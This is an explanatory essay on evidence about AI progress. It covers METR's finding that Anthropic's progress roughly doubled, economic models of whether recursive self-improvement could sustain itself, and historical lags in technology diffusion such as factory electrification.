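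METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were "closer to 1.3x or 3x" the earlier rate. Those numbers are METR's overall judgement of how wrong it might be, though some accounts, including thezvi's, present them as a confidence interval. The estimate from Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, is 1.9, with a narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only the statistical uncertainty in that trend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes METR's central judgement to most, but not all, of its staff on the project.

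METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If a company has always doubled its training compute every six months, that growth can explain why each model is better than the last, but not why its models have begun to improve faster. Compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth rate had risen. METR saw the figures it needed to check for such a rise, but readers can't repeat the check.

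According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. How much AI itself contributed remains unclear. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because a company could keep its training compute on its earlier trend while spending much more on experiments, data and staff.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution is 24% of the old pace, which would be useful to Anthropic but not dramatic. METR also thinks other causes were probably important when the acceleration began in late 2025.

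Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them and doesn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though they described "signs of life" in that direction.

Anthropic redacted the estimates of progress in algorithms, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to speed up too, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the public still has to take much of the assessment on trust.

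There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration.

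### One step at Mythos or a steeper slope

Any comparison of progress before and after October 2025 depends on that date. If someone chose it because the scores seemed to bend there, the evidence has to meet the higher standard for breaks found by searching. It seems to do so. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of 1.9 is 0.64 and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about 0.16. The test statistic is then

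W = (0.64 / 0.16)² = 16

which is well above the 8.68 that Andrews requires after a search. This is a rough calculation that takes the interval at face value, and tests of this kind raise too many false alarms when the series is short. Still, the choice of date alone probably didn't create the acceleration.

Other choices matter more. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and at 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain.

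The acceleration could also be a one-time jump. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. But it was less capable than Mythos Preview, which came out earlier, so its score puts Anthropic's second-best model on the old trend and is little evidence about the best one.

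A step the size of Mythos would raise one year's gain from 13.6 points to 19.4, or 1.4 times the earlier pace. A 1.9-fold acceleration would require a gain of nearly 26 points. If METR's earlier rate is close to Anthropic's 13.6, something beyond Mythos has to account for the remaining six points or so.

The Indian Express reports that METR had scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. The newer models weaken the single-step explanation, but three models from four months are limited evidence for a new slope. Scores on Anthropic's tests are also getting closer to the maximum, which makes differences between the best models harder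 to measure.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

A company that is catching up can show a large ratio even if the best AI in the world improves at a constant pace. In a made-up example, the leading company gains 15 points every year. A second company starts level with it, gains 10 points a year for two years and falls 10 points behind, then catches up by gaining 25 in the third year. The second company's progress has sped up by a factor of 2.5, while the leader's pace hasn't changed. The leader's pace matters more for claims about 2026–2030, so 1.4 may be a better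 guide than 1.9 to what has happened across the industry. But 1.4 would be a worse guide if other companies are also holding back better models than the ones they release.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company.

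The number isn't absurd, however. The formula for bottlenecks implies that making 55% of the work 12 times as fast doubles the overall speed. A twelvefold gain on about half of the work is therefore compatible with a twofold gain in progress, though this doesn't show that either figure is right.

Surveys with more careful questions show smaller gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast but had raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. These estimates fit steady improvement better than a sudden break. METR had reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high.

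The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Counting code doesn't require asking anyone, but Anthropic itself calls its engineers' eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what the increase implies for research. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine. Under all of them, AI had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His colleagues disagree about the assumptions. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, the eightfold increase shrinks to less than threefold,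 and the economic models would start from that smaller figure.

None of this measures the pace of progress directly, since researchers can produce more while the models improve no faster.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* compares how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help in March and October 2026, a measure closer to the question. The last two rows of this table are calculated from its figures.

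| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses the formula behind METR's time horizon:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives two equations for two unknowns. In October, β comes out at 0.46 and *h* at 2.2 hours. An 80% chance of success needs a task about three doublings shorter than that, or 16 minutes.

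Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Using a rule of thumb that this 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points, he calculates that benchmark scores imply tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

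The factors of 33 and 41 exaggerate the contrast a little because they compare real results with an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though the models come from different companies. Even a factor of 15 is a very large gap, and it fits Epoch AI's warning that the measured acceleration comes mainly from work that a computer can check.

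A gap in level doesn't by itself show that progress is slow. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months if real-world horizons doubled every four months. More importantly, Naam claims that real-world horizons don't double that fast, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The table suggests that he is right about the 80% horizon but that the choice of success rate matters a great deal. From March to October, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon was on course to double in about 19 months. OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates extrapolate from only two groups of tasks, so they could easily be wrong by a lot, especially for the 80% horizon. But the pattern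 resembles what Narayanan's team found when it tested accuracy and reliability separately.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October they also succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. The overall average can therefore rise just because researchers delegate more of the easier tasks, or stagnate because they trust better agents with harder ones.

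The OpenAI data can't show an acceleration because they begin in 2026, with no earlier pace for comparison. Google has published data for only one period, so its data don't show a pace. Both companies' data do show that progress on benchmarks and progress on real work can differ by a large factor, even inside the companies where AI has the most skilled users.

### Tasks that require judgement

METR has since tried to measure some of the work that benchmarks leave out. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November.

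*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks with checkable answers, but that models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

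Designing a good test is a fair sample of AI research, since researchers constantly have to decide what is worth measuring. The result is consistent with what Anthropic's researchers told METR about AI as an assistant. But it covers only one point in time, and a score of zero is a poor starting point for a trend, because a count of useful designs wouldn't show an improvement from hopeless to nearly useful. METR would need to grade the failures, or repeat the exercise with several generations of models, before anyone could say whether the models' judgement is improving faster than it used to.

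### Measures other than test scores

Revenue is a check on benchmarks because it reflects what customers will pay for, and companies can't easily train for it. Revenue growth seems to have clearly accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

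Much of the acceleration in combined revenue came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company always grows 3.5-fold a year and another always grows tenfold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company has sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the total.

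Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published a record of how its models' "perplexity" had improved and proposed that companies use it to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. At a perplexity of ten, the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Unlike a test, perplexity doesn't run out of questions, and companies already calculate it during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If several companies published it on the same text, outsiders could look for a change in the pace of progress without relying on benchmarks. They would still miss any speed-up from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and is one of Epoch AI's leading explanations for the acceleration of 2024.

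## Whether faster AI progress would sustain itself

Even if AI is the main reason Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, the pace may not keep rising. The speedup could be like that from hiring more staff, which stops growing when the hiring stops. Or each improvement in AI could bring the next one sooner, even if the company never added another researcher or computer chip. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "self-sustaining acceleration". In this case, the comparison with a phase transition can be literal, because the feedback has a critical strength above and below which growth follows different rules.

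### A critical value for feedback

Suppose an AI's capability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes *f* times as long as the one before. Unless *f* is exactly 1, *n* doublings take

12 × (1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f) months

| Doublings | Capability (start = 1) | f = 0.7 | f = 1 | f = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 33 months | 5 years | 7.4 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39 months | 10 years | 26 years |
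| 20 | about 1 million | 40 months | 20 years | 187 years |

If *f* is 0.7, the doublings can never take more than 12/(1 − 0.7), or 40 months, in total, however many there are. If *f* is 1, growth is an ordinary exponential. If *f* is 1.2, growth keeps slowing but never stops.

When *f* is close to the critical value of 1, the cases are hard to tell apart. Five doublings take 57 months if *f* is 0.97 and 64 months if it is 1.03. Yet the first curve reaches infinity after about 33 years, while the second keeps slowing forever.

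The same critical point appears if we trace the effects of a single improvement. Suppose a new training method makes AI 1% better, and each 1% improvement helps researchers find a further *G*%. If *G* is 0.5, the gains of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. If *G* is 0.9, they add up to 10%. If *G* is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink, and their total grows without limit. *G* plays the same role as *k*, the number of further splittings that each splitting causes in a nuclear chain reaction.

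Feedback below the critical strength still speeds up progress. If staff and computing power keep growing at a steady rate, the pace eventually levels off at 1/(1 − *G*) times what it would be without feedback. With *G* at 0.5, the pace doubles, so a company whose models have begun to improve twice as fast may have a loop with only half the critical strength.

### Why the doublings can't keep getting shorter

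With *f* at 0.7, the twentieth doubling would have to take about ten hours and the thirtieth about 17 minutes. Nobody could train a new model or run a serious experiment in that time.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". He takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster while running on those computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. This result depends on each generation taking half as long as the last.

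If every generation of AI takes at least a month, at most 48 generations fit into four years. Each can bring a larger improvement than the last, but 48 finite improvements still add up to a finite total. Growth could still be much faster than exponential.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. If no doubling could take less than a month and *f* were 0.7, the first seven doublings would take about 37 months. After that, capability would double every month, a 4,096-fold improvement each year. Growth would be exponential again, but far faster, until it ran into the limits of chips, algorithms or training data.

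Faster AI progress could be dangerous even if it didn't sustain itself. As Ord points out, a steady tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

### The standard model of research

To estimate *f*, most researchers start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of ideas. For AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result needs half the computing power. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant.

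Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed, that rate falls as *A* rises, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last. Human researchers can therefore sustain steady exponential progress only if their number keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been true of industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

AI that can do research changes *L*. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing *L* with computing power times *A* makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β), so that

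f = 2^(β − λ)

The returns parameter, *r*, is λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, *f* is below 1 and progress accelerates. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.6 and *f* is 0.81. If ideas get harder to find twice as quickly, so that β is 1, *r* drops to 0.8 and *f* rises to 1.15.

This model treats a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs. It therefore implies that enough first-year computing students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and uses a model that separates making AIs better from running more of them.

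### Limited computing power for experiments

AI research needs computing power both for experiments and for running the AI that helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models and the rest into experiments. More efficient algorithms could let a company run many more AI systems as researchers without giving it enough chips to test their ideas.

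A simple way to include this is to let research effort depend on both:

effort = researchers^(1 − e) × experiments^e

If the computing power for experiments is fixed, the loop sustains itself only if *r* is above 1/(1 − e). Tadepalli cites a figure of about two-thirds for computing's share of research spending. If *e* is two-thirds, *r* has to be above 3 instead of 1. In the example with *r* = 1.6, progress then slows down (*f* = 1.18) instead of accelerating (*f* = 0.81).

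Under that formula, enough researchers can still make up for any shortage of experiments. If in reality they can't, the shortage limits progress as the slowest step does in a weak-link model. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, and their results conflict. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means the two can replace each other fairly easily. When they considered experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was about zero, which means neither can replace the other.

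Training poses a similar problem, because some new algorithms save computing power only in very large models. Tadepalli cites a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help at any scale contributed only about a 2.6-fold gain. If AI researchers mostly discover improvements that help only in very large models, the company needs more chips before it can benefit.

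Better AI also brings in revenue, which its developer can spend on computing power and data to improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is already operating at individual companies and makes a self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. They expect it to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms, because raising money and building data centres takes time.

A loop may also exceed the critical strength for a while and then weaken. If a piece of software uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of model training until another part limits progress. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy.

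### An estimate on the knife-edge

Tadepalli, who works at the research institute GovAI, holds the number of human researchers and chips fixed and asks whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating. In his model, this requires AI to take over a larger share of research tasks (capability) and each unit of computing power to do more work on the tasks AI already performs (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Capability and efficiency each have their own returns parameter, and both parameters must be above 1 for the acceleration to continue.

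For capability, he assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. He uses METR's tasks to estimate how much research work falls into tasks of each length. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, and he calculates capability returns of 3.45.

To estimate the returns for efficiency, he divides the logarithm of the yearly improvement in AI by the logarithm of the yearly growth in staff at leading AI companies, where staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. He averages four estimates of the improvement, with half the weight on the first. The right-hand column below shows the returns each estimate would imply by itself.

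| What improved | Yearly improvement | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on science questions, leaving out better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that help at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The weighted average for efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the critical value. Excluding the last estimate would raise it to about 1.26. Tadepalli also considers counting computing power for experiments as a research input, which would lower the average to 0.80 because that computing power has grown faster than staff.

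He drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%.

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges himself, and the model leaves out a possible shortage of computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human and the complete automation of research, both of which could make one more likely.

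Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs combined. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws from the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none from the slowest fifth.

### A loop that may still be too weak

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop more directly. On past trends, raising a model's ECI score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which in turn takes about 15% more research effort. So if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, that gain supplies the extra effort needed for the next point.

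Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

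Naam has argued that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a shortfall that large would mean that each point raises research productivity by only 1.5% to 3%, and that all 16 points together make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That overlaps with the lower part of the 1.4 to 2 range from METR's May survey. Someone who believes the survey should therefore think the loop is much weaker than someone who believes Anthropic's engineers.

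The average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain is rising, and cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers grew a hundredfold in six months. In the later Slack polls at Anthropic, which are weak evidence, staff said their productivity had doubled in a few months. If AI research became twice as productive while models improved by 4.5 points or less, the loop would have reached the critical strength.

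The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list include tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and 1.5-fold, which would raise it above 40%. They observe 9%, so the tenfold estimate would reverse their conclusion. The rate of algorithmic improvement is also the largest source of Tadepalli's uncertainty.

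### What insiders expect, and what METR's findings change

In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and others. According to the Greek news site Infocom, they warn that years of AI progress might be compressed into months or less. They argue that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They say that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, and that hardware limits, the difficulty of fully automating research and diminishing returns could prevent or stop it.

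In the research model, the number of researchers alone doesn't determine whether faster progress would sustain itself. With λ at 0.8, a thousandfold increase in researchers would at first make progress about 250 times as fast. If experiments have a two-thirds weight and their computing power doesn't grow, the same increase would make progress only about six times as fast. In both cases, ideas would then start getting harder to find.

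The paper also cites Anthropic's report that its AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. These figures allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74% in five months, and putting that rate into his formula gives capability returns of just under 1, instead of 3.45. Five months of a company's own figures are weak evidence, but they suggest that capability might also be a bottleneck.

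METR's November assessment changes some of these inputs more than others. Tadepalli used METR's January figures, but faster growth in time horizons would hardly affect his result. It would help only with the condition that his model already meets comfortably, and this growth accounts for almost none of his uncertainty.

The assessment matters more for Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Replacing the engineers' fourfold estimate with this figure gives a gain of roughly 3% per ECI point, which is a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself and at the edge of Naam's range. The substitution is crude, because research effort may have to more than double to double the pace of progress. But it shows that METR's finding is compatible with a loop much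 too weak to sustain itself. The finding also doesn't meet the definition of a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing at the same time.

Companies already hold much of the missing information. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think companies could fairly easily track how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and how much of their research budget goes to computing instead of people. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. They want companies to disclose how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, a figure that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

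## How fast new capability spreads through the economy

If AI companies did reach a self-sustaining acceleration, everyone else would still have to put the results to use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, because people have to learn and firms have to reorganise. The history of past technologies mostly supports their estimate of the delay, but the effects weren't always gradual once they came.

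### How long past technologies took to arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimate that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35 years. In the version they published in 2010, the average is 45 years.

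Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so the two economists infer the date from the shape of its growth. Leaving out the terms for income, their equation is roughly

log of use = constant + steady trend + c × log(years since adoption)

The last term grows as much between years 5 and 10 as between years 50 and 100, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably adopted the technology recently. They dropped about a third of the cases because the method gave implausible or imprecise dates for them.

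| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motorships | 1788 | 118 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 |

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries shrank by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. Comin and Hobijn say this can't go on forever. If the trend had continued in a straight line after the internet, a technology invented in about 2002 would have had no lag.

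The estimated adoption lags for the newest technologies are probably too short. The economists needed more than ten years of data for each country, and their data end in 2003, so a country that took 15 years to adopt the internet couldn't be included. Almost none of the estimated internet lags exceeds 11 years, which is about the longest the data could show. But lags had already shortened between steamships and aircraft, and this problem hardly affects the estimates for those technologies.

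*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, has since extended the work to 31 technologies. It finds an average lag of 41 years, but only two years for 4G mobile networks. The lag was 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. Those long lags depend on the starting date chosen, which for electric cars is that of a 1973 General Motors prototype. Similarly, AI's lag is very short if measured from ChatGPT in 2022, but more than 60 years if measured from the first AI programs of the 1950s.

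In Comin and Hobijn's model, firms pay a one-off cost to adopt a new method, and the cost is highest for the most advanced methods, so firms often do better to wait. This reason for delay is weak for software that runs on computers and phones people already own, so the lag for AI should be short.

But a technology can arrive in a country without being used heavily there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates arrival from use by fitting similar growth curves to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Late adoption shifts a country's curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Their two-year figure for 4G counts people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. By that standard AI has already arrived almost everywhere, and the open question is how much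 work people do with it.

### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to supply half, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, puts the share at about 78% in 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

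Expensive electricity caused part of the delay. Prices fell substantially only after about 1914, as large regional power stations replaced small local plants. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay mainly to existing factories, which were built for steam and water power and still worked. Replacing them was unprofitable, so owners added electric motors to them. In this "group drive" system, one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines through belts.

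The rearranged factories that Narayanan describes depended on "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could have a single storey and lighter walls, and managers could change one department without stopping the others.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose abruptly. For about three decades, output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the change. Slow adoption therefore didn't rule out a structural break, which came when electric motors already supplied about half of factory power.

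The timing of the surge also depended on wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. This gave employers a new reason to get more from each worker. Even a perfect understanding of electric motors in 1900 would therefore not have been enough to predict when the surge would come.

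Software users don't have to wait for a building to wear out, which removes the largest cause of the delay. But a firm that gives its staff a chatbot and leaves their jobs unchanged is doing something like group drive. Its old computer systems still work, and replacing them may not pay either.

Even the productivity surge of the 1920s was much weaker outside manufacturing. David and Wright report that productivity rose 76% over ten years in manufacturing and 22% in the private economy as a whole, or about 5.8% and 2.0% a year.

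### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Firms have to spend time reorganising to use a new technology, and national statistics mostly don't count the result as an investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this omission can make a useful technology appear to add nothing to productivity at first, and later appear to add more than it does.

In a made-up example, a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity, although the firm has been building something valuable. The next year all 100 are back in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28%, although the firm is only 15% more productive than when it started. The J-curve can therefore make a gradual improvement look like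 a sudden take-off.

Economists usually calculate productivity growth as whatever part of output growth they can't explain by extra inputs:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The formula errs when firms produce assets that nobody counts as output, and errs in the opposite direction later, when firms use those assets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices to estimate the value of these uncounted assets. If a firm's market value tends to rise by more than it spends on computers, the researchers treat the excess as the value of the accompanying training and redesign.

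The cause clearly applies to software, which had the strongest effect in the historical data, ahead of computer hardware. The corrected level of American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The increase in that gap adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over those 13 years. The effect of AI was still small.

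Share prices are a risky guide during a boom because investors' excessive optimism or a company's lack of competition can raise them. The theory can also explain almost any result, since weak growth can be read as the investment phase and strong growth as the return on that investment. To test it, someone would have to predict when growth will pick up.

### How far AI had spread by 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it broadened the question to any business function, the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. On the new question, the share then rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

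If adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, those two figures imply that half of firms will use AI by about 2030. By the same calculation, AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast as electric motors did between 1899 and 1919. But this comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because the figures for motors measure how much of the work electricity did, while a firm counts as using AI even if it only occasionally drafts letters with it.

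Figures for individuals show the same gap between any use and heavy use. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that use of generative AI rose from roughly 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Workers used it in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

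Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and "annualised" means that a company has scaled up a recent short period to a full year. Even if all of it came from American customers, the combined total would be about 0.4% of the US economy. That is enormous for two young companies but small for a technology that is supposed to have transformed everyone else's work. (Customers may of course gain much more than they pay.)

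Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in software, where adoption has gone furthest, code has increased much more than releases. The extra releases may not reach many users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found up to 180% more coding activity but no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

### Whether economists credit AI with faster growth

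The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the J-curve paper, thinks the productivity gains from AI have begun to arrive. In February 2026 he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) also reports his finding that a "small cohort of power users" uses AI agents to complete whole streams of work in hours instead of weeks. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, sees signs of AI's effect in the information and communication industries.

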